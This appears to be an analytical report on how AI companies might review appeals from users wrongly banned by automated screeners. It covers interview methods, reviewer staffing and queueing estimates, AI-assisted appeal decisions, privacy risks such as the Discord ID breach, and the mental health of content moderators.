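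Users may not like structured interviews. According to *Novice Interviewees’ Faulty Beliefs about Interview Structure* (Bonaccio and Powell, 2020), managers and interviewees both prefer unstructured ones. The 33 inexperienced interviewees in its focus groups thought structure hurt their own chances. In *Applicants’ Faith in Recruiters’ Intuition Predicts Process Favorability* (2023), a study of 345 people, participants also thought recruiters were much better than laypeople at judging applicants from CVs and interviews. A banned user who asks for "a proper conversation with a human" may be asking for an unstructured interview, the kind least likely to produce the right answer.

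### Asking for facts that someone can check

If liars show few reliable signs of lying, training reviewers to watch more closely won't help much. Their questions have to draw out a difference between honest and dishonest people. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher took this approach in a 2014 study of verifiable details, such as the name of a witness or a purchase made by card. Liars included fewer of these details than honest people did, presumably because an investigator could check them.

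In a related method, the interviewer holds back what they already know until the other person has given a full account. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested it in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who questioned mock suspects. Trainees who had learned the method told liars from honest suspects about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. This was one experiment with invented crimes, so the figure may be too optimistic. But the method suits an AI company, which usually has the user's prompts and their timestamps.

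A reviewer could ask a banned user who claims to be a penetration tester to describe the job before revealing which prompts led to the ban. A genuine tester should be able to give the client's name, the dates and the systems involved, which the reviewer can then check against the logs and with the client. Most of the interview's value comes from these checks, so it matters little whether the user sounded confident.

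This method conflicts with the user's need to know the accusation, so a reviewer who withholds the prompts at first should reveal them before the interview ends and let the user respond. Missing details are also weak evidence of guilt. An honest tester may have forgotten the date of a job from last spring, or may have signed an agreement not to name the client. In the second case, the reviewer could ask whether the client would contact the company.

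### Who gains from an interview, and who loses

An interview can quickly clear up a misunderstanding because the reviewer can ask follow-up questions, which a form doesn't allow. For example, a reviewer puzzled by the CVs in the recruiter tanwe's prompts could have asked whose they were and what tanwe wanted ChatGPT to do with them.

An interview also helps people who explain themselves better in speech than in writing. It can help those who lack the standard documents, too. They might not think to mention a former supervisor who could vouch for them until the reviewer asks who else knows about the project. Some users will value being heard, even if the reviewer upholds the denial.

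The same format puts other people at a disadvantage. Someone with a strong accent or a stammer may come across as unsure. An autistic person may avoid eye contact, and a deaf person may need an interpreter or captions. A user in Nairobi may have to take a call at midnight to suit a reviewer in California. The reviewer also can't be sure who is speaking, since one person can impersonate another on a call.

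Structuring the interview may reduce some of this unfairness. Huffcutt and Murphy point out in *Structured interviews* that such interviews affect racial groups less unequally than other strong hiring methods, including work samples and tests of job knowledge. That finding doesn't cover accent or disability. It also comes from hiring, where employers can expect every candidate to speak the language of the job, while an AI company's users speak many languages.

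Judges do about as well reading a transcript as hearing a voice, so a company loses little by letting users answer the same questions in writing. It also should not treat a refusal to be interviewed as a sign of guilt, because a nervous or disabled user may have good reason to refuse.

### Interviews conducted by software

Software could interview people at any hour and in many languages. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI interviewer in a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

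Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were 12% more likely than those interviewed by a person to receive a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. They rated the experience about as highly. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. In the transcripts, the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, which may explain the better results.

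The study's results are encouraging for using AI to gather facts in appeals. An AI interviewer could ask every penetration tester for the client, dates and systems involved, follow up on vague answers, and pass a transcript to a human reviewer, who would still decide the appeal.

The experiment provides no evidence that software can decide whether an appellant is telling the truth. The AI made no hiring decisions, and the job applicants mostly had no reason to pretend to be someone else, whereas some appellants will be intent on misuse. Staying in a call-centre job for a month is also a poor measure of whether someone would use a dangerous capability responsibly. There was little evidence on automated interviewing before this experiment. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough studies of newer methods, such as recorded video interviews, to compare them with traditional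 ones.

The job applicants' preference for AI may not carry over either, because they had not just lost something through a machine's mistake. A user whose account a screener has closed may be much less willing to explain the error to another piece of software, especially if nobody has said that a person will read the transcript.

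## How many reviewers does it take, and can AI do part of the work?

At 15 minutes per appeal, Anthropic would have needed about 117 full-time reviewers to handle the appeals it received in the first half of 2026. Interviewing every appellant for an hour would have required another 468. Few companies will hire that many people, so they have to decide which appeals get the most attention and how much of the work to give to software. In one small study of appeals by online sellers, software nearly always reached the same decision as a human reviewer. There is still a stronger case for letting software collect evidence than for letting it decide appeals.

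### A staffing estimate

The calculation is simple:

reviewers = appeals × hours per appeal ÷ working hours per reviewer

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months. If each appeal takes 15 minutes to review, the total is 99,500 hours. That is work for about 117 people if each works 850 hours in half a year, or about 33 hours a week. The 15 minutes and the 850 hours are assumptions.

| Hypothetical case | Hours in half a year | Reviewers |
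|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per appeal | 99,500 | 117 |
| Same, plus a one-hour interview for 5% of appellants | 119,400 | 140 |
| Same, plus a one-hour interview for everyone | 497,500 | 585 |
| 15 minutes per appeal, but 5 in 100 banned users appeal instead of 3.5 | 142,500 | 168 |
| 15 minutes per appeal, but 10 in 100 banned users appeal | 285,000 | 335 |
| 15 minutes per appeal, plus 100,000 appeals after a bad screener update | 124,500 | 146 |

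The estimate leaves out managers, interpreters and anyone who checks the reviewers' work. Treating users better, with clearer notices and easier forms, would also cost money, because more banned users would probably appeal and the staff would have to grow in proportion.

In the last row, a faulty update wrongly bans 500,000 people in one day, and a fifth of them appeal. The users need their accounts that week, and clearing the appeals in a week would take about 765 extra reviewers, compared with only 29 if the work were spread over half a year. A company that normally kept 10% more reviewers than it needed would take more than a year to catch up.

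### How long does a review take?

Published figures for similar work vary widely. Content moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). At that rate, about 19 seconds per item, two or three people could review all of Anthropic's appeals.

ADR Center, at the other extreme, settles disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *Service Fees* allows up to two hours for a basic case, which involves one user, one piece of content and no new legal questions. The platform pays €500 for the decision, or up to €1,500 in a complex case. ADR Center set these prices after handling more than 350 cases. At two hours each, Anthropic's appeals would need about 936 reviewers, and at €500 each they would cost €199 million for the half-year.

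An assumption of 15 minutes falls between the two, but neither closely matches an appeal to an AI company. A moderator usually judges a single post, while ADR Center has to write a formal decision as an outsider. The time each appeal takes is also likely to vary widely. If nine in ten took 5 minutes and the tenth took 105, the average would be 15 minutes. A manager who gave reviewers 15 minutes for every case would then allow too much time for most appeals and too little for the difficult ones. The Queensland research found that moderators with high targets often put the quickest items first, which can lead to wrong removals.

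Giving a few people a thorough second review would require few extra reviewers. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the reports that very large platforms filed under the Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Users took about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided themselves. Anthropic would need only eight more reviewers if it gave a two-hour second review to 1% of the people whose appeals it rejected.

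### Why a short review can take months

The time a reviewer spends on a case is usually a small part of the user's wait. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* calls the reviewer's time "review time" or "handling time", and describes separate targets for the length of the whole process. A company can meet a 15-minute target for handling time while its users wait for weeks.

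According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre, another dispute body under the Digital Services Act, took an average of 65 days to decide a case. It gives platforms 30 days to send the disputed content. In 72% of its decisions, more than 7,000 in all, the platform never sent it, and the centre found for the user by default. Most of these users had lost an account, and many complained to the centre that the process had failed them. More reviewers would not have helped in these cases, because the centre had no content to review.

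Growth may also have slowed the centre down. Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) described the centre's average handling time as "a few weeks". The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. The two reports may not measure time in the same way, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A backlog grows whenever appeals arrive faster than reviewers decide them. Anthropic receives about 2,200 appeals a day. If its reviewers could decide only 2,000, the backlog would reach 18,000 after 90 days, and a new appellant would wait nine days if reviewers took cases in order. Hiring enough people to decide 2,200 a day would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it.

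Small teams of specialists have a further difficulty. Suppose one biologist reviews all appeals about virology, and each takes a day on average. If appeals arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the review starts:

wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of working time that the biologist is busy. The average wait is four days when u is 80% and 19 days when it is 95%. A company that keeps its only expert fully occupied to save money will make virologists wait a long time. A large pool of general reviewers copes better, because a slow case holds up only one of them.

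### Deeper checks, longer waits

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has longer target review times for access that requires deeper checks. The target for Defense Access is two days, and applicants verify their identity or business, describe their work and confirm that they use certain security controls. For Red Team Access, the tier for offensive testing, Anthropic also has to assess evidence of the applicant's work. The target is two weeks, and reviews are running late. Specialized Access, for teams that test systems such as power grids, has no target because Anthropic examines every applicant in depth with the US government.

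Small mistakes can add more delay than the check itself. Applicants can't edit a submitted application, and they must wait seven days after a refusal before trying again. If the link to a Red Team applicant's certificate doesn't work, the applicant could lose five weeks even if Anthropic met its target both times, unless Anthropic asked for the missing evidence instead of refusing the application.

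Access to a lower tier during the wait reduces the harm for some applicants. A company's security team can analyse malware during that time and confirm that a reported weakness is real, although it can't yet use Claude for penetration testing. A testing firm gains less, because attacking clients' systems is its main business. It also needs a separate approval to work for clients, and the target for that approval is about a week.

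A banned user has no such halfway stage. A provider could create one for ordinary accounts, for example by restoring basic chat with a low usage limit during the appeal. Under the rule given earlier, this makes sense when someone misusing the account could do little harm before the appeal is decided.

### Ways to ration review

#### Sorting by stakes

Online services commonly use algorithms to order moderators' queues so that the most harmful or most widely seen posts come first, according to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. An AI company could order appeals by what the user stands to lose, so that a freelancer with a deadline would go ahead of someone who uses Claude for recipes.

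If reviewers take urgent appeals first and more keep arriving, they may never reach the less urgent ones. A provider therefore needs a maximum wait, after which any appeal moves to the front of the queue. People who understate their losses also wait longer, because the provider mostly has to take their word for how much is at stake.

Publicity can also unofficially give a case priority. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently by mistake. Anthropic restored the accounts after the company complained on social media, while other users said they had been filling in the appeal form for months. The order of events doesn't prove that the complaint helped, but when a provider has no official way to recognise urgent cases, people have to find other ways to get them noticed.

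#### Sampling

Reviewing a random tenth of the appeals would take about 12 people instead of 117, but would leave nine in ten appellants without an answer, however good their cases were.

Sampling works better as a first step. Suppose a provider groups appeals by the reason for the ban and reviews 400 from each group, which takes 100 hours per group. If reviewers overturn 10% of one sample, the rate for the whole group is probably between 7% and 13%. If they overturn 60% of another, the provider knows that something has gone badly wrong and can review every appeal in that group or reverse all the bans. Honest users in the first group lose out, because the mistaken bans there are too scattered to show up as a pattern.

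#### Reversing a whole batch

When one fault has caused many denials, a provider can reverse them all at once, as OpenAI did after its mistaken suspensions in June 2026. Doing this for the 500,000 bans in the example above would save 25,000 hours of reviewing.

A batch reversal will also give some misusers their accounts back. For ordinary accounts, where the earlier example required 80% certainty, it does more good than harm if more than 80% of the people in the batch are legitimate. The provider could leave out any account with separate evidence of serious misuse.

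People the provider leaves out of the batch lose out, and some may never realise that a screener was responsible. OpenAI once found that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited some accounts, whose owners had noticed only that their usage limits on its coding tool Codex ran out too fast. The provider has to search its records for everyone the fault affected, including those who never appealed and those whose appeals it has already rejected.

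#### Fees and deposits

A refundable deposit is meant to deter people who expect to lose. With a deposit of $10, an honest user with an 80% chance of winning loses $2 on average, and a spammer with a 5% chance loses $9.50. From March 2027, the payments company Klarna will charge businesses a fee of this kind when they appeal certain decisions about disputed payments and lose.

However, honest users may not know that their chances are good. If they have read that about one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeds, they may expect to lose the deposit and decide not to appeal. Ten dollars also matters more to a student in Lagos than to a firm in London, and a determined attacker would pay it. A provider that kept the deposits would earn money by rejecting appeals.

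The EU's dispute bodies instead charge most of the cost to the platform, which pays all the fees if the user wins, according to the European Commission. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Trust Launches EU Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Service* reported that Appeals Centre Europe would charge users a nominal fee and refund it if they won, but the centre now charges them nothing.

ADR Center also halves its price, to €250, if the platform reverses its decision before the ruling, which gives the platform a reason to look again early. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that 35.8% of completed cases at another body, User Rights, ended with the platform backing down in this way. At one platform the share was more than half and at another about 2%, so much depends on whether the company is willing to reconsider. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

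Platforms may also suspend people who keep filing baseless complaints. They did this 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, and YouTube accounted for over 90% of the suspensions. This saves reviewers' time without charging anyone. It could be unfair to a penetration tester, though, if the same screener keeps blocking the tester's work and the repeated complaints look baseless.

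#### Letting institutions vouch for users

A provider can also pass some of the checking to universities and companies. Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply for access to biological AI tools through their institution, which would confirm who they are and what they plan to do. The provider would only have to decide which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues expect this to add little work for researchers, who already need approval for laboratory projects and grants.

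Researchers outside trusted institutions would lose the most. Those inside could also lose access through no fault of their own, because an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for everyone there. Feldman and colleagues also want providers to share lists of people and institutions they have excluded. This would stop someone who misused one provider's tool from moving to another, but anyone excluded by mistake would also be denied by every provider using the list. Providers would need a quick way to remove names from it.

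#### Making fewer denials that need a review

A company can also reduce the number of appeals by closing fewer accounts. OpenAI has said it plans to replace most account-level cyber checks with checks on individual requests. A user would then lose one answer instead of access to a model. People whose ordinary work looks suspicious might still have dozens of requests blocked, with no single block serious enough to justify a reviewer's time.

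### Can AI decide appeals?

Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested AI on appeals by sellers whom a large online shopping platform had penalised. Two of the three researchers work at Amazon. One platform employee makes a first decision on each appeal, and a more senior one re-examines the rejections. The researchers noticed that the senior reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had made extra checks, such as confirming an invoice with a supplier. A model that saw only the first reviewer's file would have lacked this new information, so it could not have reasoned its way to the same answer.

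The researchers therefore recorded past cases as chains of four links: the evidence, the checks that reviewers made on it, what each check implied, and the decision. They also marked where the senior reviewer had disagreed with the first one. The system handles a new appeal in five steps:

1. It identifies the reasons for the first rejection.
2. It finds 20 similar past cases and narrows them to five.
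3. It works out which checks settled the same dispute in those cases.
4. It searches the new file for evidence that would satisfy each check.
5. It approves or rejects the appeal, or asks for more information if an essential check has no evidence behind it.

The language model underneath was Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers did not retrain.

| Method | Agreement with the senior reviewer |
|---|---|
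| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| Language model with similar past cases as plain text | 63.0% |
| Language model that may ask for more information | 87.5% |
| Full system | 95.8% |

Judging by the percentages, the test had only 24 to 27 cases, so the last two rows probably differ by just two appeals. The scoring also favoured systems that could ask for more information, because a request counted as correct if the senior reviewer had relied on checks that the file could not support. Part of the improvement therefore came from cases the software did not decide.

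The platform then used the system on 136 live appeals, and the system agreed with the senior reviewer on 132 of them (97.1%, though the paper's abstract gives 96.3%). The reviewer had approved all 47 appeals that the system approved. The detailed results imply that the system rejected one seller whom the reviewer reinstated.

Forty-seven correct approvals in a row is a good result for a shop, but the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as 6%. A company would need about 3,000 approvals without a mistake to show that a system met the 99.9% standard suggested earlier for the most dangerous capabilities. It would also need to know the truth about each user. Du and colleagues instead measured agreement with a person, so software that copied the person's mistakes would have received a perfect score. If the human reviewers saw the software's answer before deciding, automation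 bias could also have raised the agreement.

### Overturned cases took more work

In the 27 test cases, Du and colleagues counted an average of 4.89 investigative steps when the reviewer overturned the rejection and 2.00 when the reviewer did not. One appeal, over a food product past its expiry date, went through three stages in 107 days. The file grew from 2 facts to 13, and the final review included a direct check with the supplier and evidence that the seller had one defect in 4,523 transactions.

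This evidence is thin because only eight of the 27 sellers failed to get the rejection overturned. The paper also labels the averages in one place as the system's, so they may leave out some checks that people made. And the extra work may not have caused the overturns, since a single forged invoice can be enough to uphold a rejection, while a reviewer who is inclined to approve may have to rule out several problems first.

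In either case, time pressure would most hurt people with good appeals. A reviewer with a strict quota can reject an appeal after two checks but may need five to justify overturning a denial.

### A second model may repeat the first one's mistake

Anthropic says that the classifiers it uses to enforce its rules are Claude models, either specially trained or given instructions. If another Claude model decided the appeals, it might repeat the classifiers' mistakes, such as mistaking "exploit development" in a CV for an attack. A model from another company might repeat fewer of these mistakes, but it could have learned similar associations from similar text.

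In the earlier example of a service with 10 million users, the screener wrongly denied 49,950 people. Suppose a second model reviews those denials, and that in a test on ordinary legitimate users it wrongly rejects 10% of them. If its mistakes are independent of the screener's, it will uphold about 5,000 of the wrongful denials. If it misreads the same phrases as the screener and upholds 70% of them, about 35,000 people will still be denied access. The second model would score the same in the test on ordinary users in either case. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure how often the second model upholds wrongful denials by testing it on people whom the screener is known to have wrongly denied.

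Even two models with completely different training could make the same mistake if both read the same incomplete file. For example, neither can take into account a client's permission for a security test if nobody has asked for it.

### Software that gathers evidence

If software could grant appeals but only a person could refuse them, software could not turn down an honest user's appeal. But Anthropic overturned only about one ban for every ten appeals, so if software handled all the successful appeals perfectly, it would replace about 12 of the 117 reviewers. Most of the potential reduction in reviewers would come from automating refusals, where mistakes keep honest people out.

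Software that gathers evidence can save time on both. When a penetration tester appeals, the software could compare the test dates with the account's history and look up the client in a public register. The reviewer would get a file with the gaps already marked. Du and colleagues' system works this way when it requests more information, because it specifies the missing check instead of guessing. If this preparation cut the reviewer's time from 15 minutes to 8, Anthropic would need about 62 reviewers.

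If software asked the interview questions and a person spent five minutes on each transcript, interviewing everyone would take about 39 extra reviewers instead of 468.

The reviewer must still be able to open the original documents and contact the client. If the software's summary left out the client's confirmation, a reviewer who read only the summary would reject an honest tester, and the file would show that a human had decided the case.

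## What does review cost in users' privacy and reviewers' health?

A reviewer who opens the original file of an appeal reads material the user may have thought nobody would see, some of it distressing. Hiding part of the file can protect the user's privacy and spare the reviewer distress, but it also makes mistakes harder to spot. In the best-documented privacy failure, in 2025, an intruder gained access to identity documents that users of the chat service Discord had submitted for age-related appeals. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who review denials of access to AI, so the evidence on health comes from content moderators. About a quarter of the moderators in one survey, and a third in another, reported moderate to severe psychological distress.

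### What people have to reveal

Someone who appeals a ban is asking a stranger to read their conversations. A user may have asked the same chatbot about an illness, a debt and a piece of code, and the reviewer may have to read about the first two to understand the third. The conversations can also contain other people's confidential information. The recruiter tanwe had pasted in job candidates' CVs, and a penetration tester's report may list weaknesses that the client hasn't fixed.

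Vetted access requires more documents than an ordinary appeal, and a refused applicant who tries again may have to send still more.

| Material | Example | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The prompts that led to a ban | The provider's reviewers |
| Identity document and selfie | A passport and a live photo, for an individual who applies to Anthropic's cyber programme | Persona, and Anthropic if it reviews the result |
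| Payment details | Card charges the user doesn't recognise, in an appeal to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Employer | The firm's address and registration number, or the name of the person who leads its testing team | Anthropic |
| Past work | A redacted test report, a contract or a client's reference | Anthropic |
| Research plans | Grant documents, under Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools | The tool's developer |
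| Work on power grids and similar systems | The tests that an applicant can't do with a lower tier of access | Anthropic, and presumably the US officials who help it review these applications |

Checking the evidence can also reveal private information. If a reviewer phones a researcher's colleague and mentions a ban, the colleague learns that an AI company suspected the researcher of misconduct. The reviewer could ask about the project without giving the reason for the call.

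Only one interviewee told Carter and Butchello about scientists' fear of identifying themselves, so nobody knows how common it is. Other interviewees worried about trust more broadly. If a US national laboratory ran a platform for biological tools, for example, some users from other countries might find it difficult to take part. A foreign company that tests power grids could have the same difficulty with Anthropic's top tier.

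Age checks affect people who use a false name for good reasons, such as survivors of abuse and political dissidents. Some would rather lose features than upload a passport, according to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) by EFF, a US digital rights group that campaigns against such checks. EFF also argues, without giving error rates, that software which guesses age from a face is less reliable for people of colour, trans people and disabled people. If so, these groups will more often have to send documents to correct a mistake, and some people in them have no document or one that no longer matches their appearance.

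### The Discord breach

Discord announced a data breach on 3 October 2025. Six days later, its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimated that the intruder, who wanted a ransom, may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A contractor had used the photos to review age-related appeals. The intruder may also have taken names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. Discord said that passwords, full card numbers and users' ordinary conversations were safe.

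Discord blamed the breach on 5CA, a company that provided part of its customer support. According to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*, 5CA replied that nobody had hacked it and that it had never handled identity documents for Discord. 5CA suggested that "human error" might be the cause but didn't explain what the error was.

The attackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had used the login of a support agent at an outsourcing company to spend 58 hours inside Discord's support system. According to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*, they also claimed to have data on 5.5 million users and 2.1 million photos of identity documents. Discord disputes this. Attackers who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate. Discord also had a reason to keep its estimate low, because *Discord Sued After User Info Leaked In Breach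 Of Vendor* (Kim, 2025) reported that it was already facing a proposed class action.

Part of the cause, according to later reporting by EFF, was that Discord had sent identity documents through its general support system, together with everyday complaints. Discord now uses companies that specialise in age checks. In June 2026 a notice filed with Maine's attorney general listed more than 10 million people as affected by a Discord breach. SC Media's *Discord data breach claim filed with Maine AG raises red flags* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt the notice, including that an individual filed it from a personal Gmail address.

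If the attackers' account of their method is right, one support agent's login was enough to reach tens of thousands of identity documents. How many documents an intruder can find also depends on how long the company keeps them:

documents held = documents received per day × days each one is kept

Suppose a company receives 2,200 appeals a day, as Anthropic does, and each includes an identity document. If the company deletes each document after a week, an intruder could find about 15,400 at any time. If it keeps them for a year, an intruder could find about 803,000.

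### Why Anthropic keeps records of approved users' work

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give up some privacy even if they never appeal. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled, to help detect and limit misuse. These users are blocked less often than the public, so if someone lied to get in, the record of what they did may be the only sign that they lied.

By default, the programme also requires that people can review the flags raised by Anthropic's automated systems. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such review. As of October 2026, Bedrock customers could join the programme only if they had an exemption from data retention.

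An organisation that already has such an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero data retention. Anthropic limits this to internal use, meaning security work on the organisation's own systems. A testing firm apparently can't use the exemption for client work, although its clients' secrets may be the most sensitive material it has. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which might suit such firms better.

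Keeping no data also removes evidence that could clear an honest user. If Anthropic withdrew access from an exempt organisation over a suspicious request, the reviewer might have to rely on the organisation's own logs. The reviewer would have reason to doubt even an honest organisation's logs, because a dishonest one could have edited its own.

### What each safeguard takes from the reviewer

| Safeguard | What it keeps private | What the reviewer loses |
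|---|---|---|
| Show only the flagged passages | Unrelated conversations | Context that might explain the passage |
| Delete documents after the decision | The documents of everyone whose case is closed | The chance to check the decision again |
| Prove one fact without revealing identity | Name, address and document number | A way to investigate a failed check |
| Let an institution vouch for the user | Details that the institution already holds | First-hand evidence |
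| Use the company's own staff | The file, from one more company | Extra help when appeals surge |

A reviewer who saw only the phrases "penetration testing" and "exploit development" in tanwe's file would know little more than the screener did. It would be better to show reviewers the flagged passage and the messages around it first, and let them open more after recording a reason. Users could also agree to a wider search, since the rest of a conversation may help their case. But limiting what reviewers read may be bad for them, because the flagged passages are probably the most disturbing ones in the file, and someone who reads nothing else could see more distressing material per hour.

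Deleting documents hardly affects the reviewer's work if the provider waits until the deadline for a further appeal has passed. The provider can keep a short note of what each document showed, such as "passport matches the name on the account". The note won't help if the provider later suspects that the passport was forged.

A provider can do some age checks without seeing a document. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says the company's face-scanning software runs on the user's device and sends back only an age group. Biometric Update's *Discord apologizes for Persona snafu, delays global age verification rollout* reports that Discord tested Persona in the UK in January 2026 and decided not to use it because Persona didn't meet a new rule that face scans must never leave the phone. Discord's decision shows that companies can set a stricter standard than ChatGPT users get when they send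 Persona a selfie to prove their age, though it doesn't show that Persona mishandled anyone's data.

If software on a phone mistakes a 30-year-old for a teenager, no reviewer can look at the scan, so the user needs another way to prove their age. Discord accepts identity documents and is developing a credit card check. EFF points out that outsiders can rarely inspect the system, so users have to trust that it works as described. Proof of a single fact, such as age, is less useful when the dispute is about someone's purpose or a client's permission.

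Vouching moves the privacy problem to another organisation. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform for biological tools could serve an existing community, such as researchers with the same funder, and use membership as evidence that someone is legitimate. This would spare many scientists extra paperwork. But a scientist who is afraid of losing a grant may have more reason to hide which tools they use from their funder than from any other organisation.

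How much each login can open may matter more than whether reviewers are employees or contractors. The Discord breach seems to be a reason to use in-house staff, but an intruder can steal an employee's password too. If reviewers could open documents only for the cases assigned to them, a stolen password would expose a few dozen people instead of thousands. Reviewers would then need a separate way to see linked accounts.

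Of these measures, prompt deletion and narrow logins take the least from the reviewer, so a provider has little excuse for not using them.

### What surveys of content moderators found

Content moderators check dull material such as spam, but also scenes of violence and sexual abuse. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. Most were men in their twenties or early thirties, and more than 60% worked in Asia.

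The survey measured distress with the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week with a total score from 0 to 40. The survey repeated much of an earlier anonymous online survey by Spence and others.

| Result | Earlier online survey | 2025 survey of one company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, which is associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
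| Low wellbeing on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The earlier survey may have attracted people whom the job had harmed. That is less of a problem in the newer survey, because 80% of the company's moderators took part. The moderators' average distress score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population. In another study, 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. These groups differ in age and country, so moderation may not account for the whole gap.

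Moderators who saw upsetting material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also scored nearly 9 points higher on a 17-to-85 scale of trauma from other people's suffering. Those who saw such material weekly or monthly did about as well as those who saw it less often.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) says that a 2021 review by Steiger and others drew attention to the long-term psychological harm of moderation. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator treated in Barcelona for post-traumatic stress disorder. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, and a case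 that Meta settled after moderators accused it of failing to protect them. These individual cases don't show how many other moderators the work has harmed, and the settlement doesn't necessarily mean that Meta accepted the claim.

### Does the material cause the distress?

The surveys can't show whether exposure causes distress, because they questioned each person only once. They also asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing. Someone who is already anxious may find more of the same content upsetting and so report more exposure. Distress could therefore partly cause the higher reported exposure. The moderators most harmed by the job may also have left before the surveys, which would make the work look safer than it is.

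Savio and colleagues tried to follow 311 moderators over time. The moderators worked at TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to online platforms, and all of them could attend a training programme meant to help them cope. They answered questions in their first three months and again after 5–10 months in the job, and some answered a third time after 11–16 months.

Among the 131 people who answered all three times, average trauma scores rose slightly, from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, as did average burnout scores, from 16.9 to 18.0 on a similar scale. Both averages stayed in the low range, which is reassuring because the company's moderators review highly graphic material.

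But 180 people had no third result, and the researchers don't know how many of them had quit. Their starting scores, calculated from the published averages, were slightly worse, at 21.8 for trauma and 18.0 for burnout. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they would also fit with struggling people being more likely to leave.

General stress shows a similar problem. The average score was 12.0 among new moderators and 15.1 among those in the last group, which crosses the line from low to moderate stress. The researchers added this question late, so nobody answered it at both the first and last stage. The increase may therefore reflect differences between the groups rather than a change in any moderator's stress.

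The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the training helped. Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, argue that withholding support from some moderators would have been unethical, and suggest comparing different programmes instead. TaskUs tests applicants for resilience before hiring them, so its staff may cope better than moderators elsewhere.

The evidence makes it likely that frequent exposure to the material harms some moderators. The work can lead to severe illness, but researchers don't know how much of the distress reported in surveys comes from the material and how much comes from low pay, quotas or trouble at home.

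### How reviewing appeals may differ

A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each appeal would decide about 32 cases in an eight-hour shift, while a moderator may judge about 1,500 items. The reviewer should therefore see fewer disturbing scenes, but spend more time on each one and on the person appealing. The reviewer might read the weeks of conversation that led up to a violent paragraph, which a moderator might see on its own.

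Even so, if, hypothetically, 3% of appeals contained disturbing material, a reviewer would see about one such case a day. Spence and DeMarco found more distress with daily exposure.

Reviewers also deal with appellants, some of whom will be furious, while others may write that they will lose their job without the account. Research on volunteer moderators, who often belong to the communities they police, has found that harassment is common and that many moderators feel guilty or unappreciated. Lawyers may be a closer comparison for the longer cases. A review of studies cited by Spence and DeMarco found high rates of secondary trauma among legal professionals whose clients had been through traumatic events.

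Customer contact may be a strain even without disturbing material. Spence and DeMarco surveyed a company where 89 moderators had moved from customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that the counselling the company designed for moderators may explain the improvement. Another possible explanation is that some people would rather look at bad posts than answer angry customers, and a reviewer of appeals may have to do both.

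A reviewer may also feel responsible for a freelancer's lost income after upholding a ban, or for an attack after restoring an account. Moderators make similar choices, but an appeal includes the person's name and story, which may make a mistake harder to forget.

The work inside AI companies that most resembles reviewing appeals is red-teaming, in which staff try to make a model produce harmful output and record the results. *When Testing AI Tests Us* recounts how four red-teamers from Meta asked attendees at a hacker convention in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams" because of the subjects they handle. Red-teamers have to invent the harmful requests themselves. Reviewers of appeals don't, but they know that a real person wrote what they are reading, and sometimes that the person meant it.

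Harm to reviewers can also affect their decisions. Some moderators in earlier research described becoming cynical, detached and less sensitive to what they saw. A cynical reviewer may stop believing honest users, so protecting reviewers' health may also make decisions on appeals more accurate.

### What might protect reviewers

A company can limit exposure by spreading the disturbing cases across all its reviewers or by giving them to a few specialists. At the same hypothetical rate of 3%, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in half a year would include about 11,900 disturbing cases. If all 117 reviewers from the earlier estimate shared them, each would see about four a week. If four specialists handled them all, each would see about 115 a week and hardly anything else.

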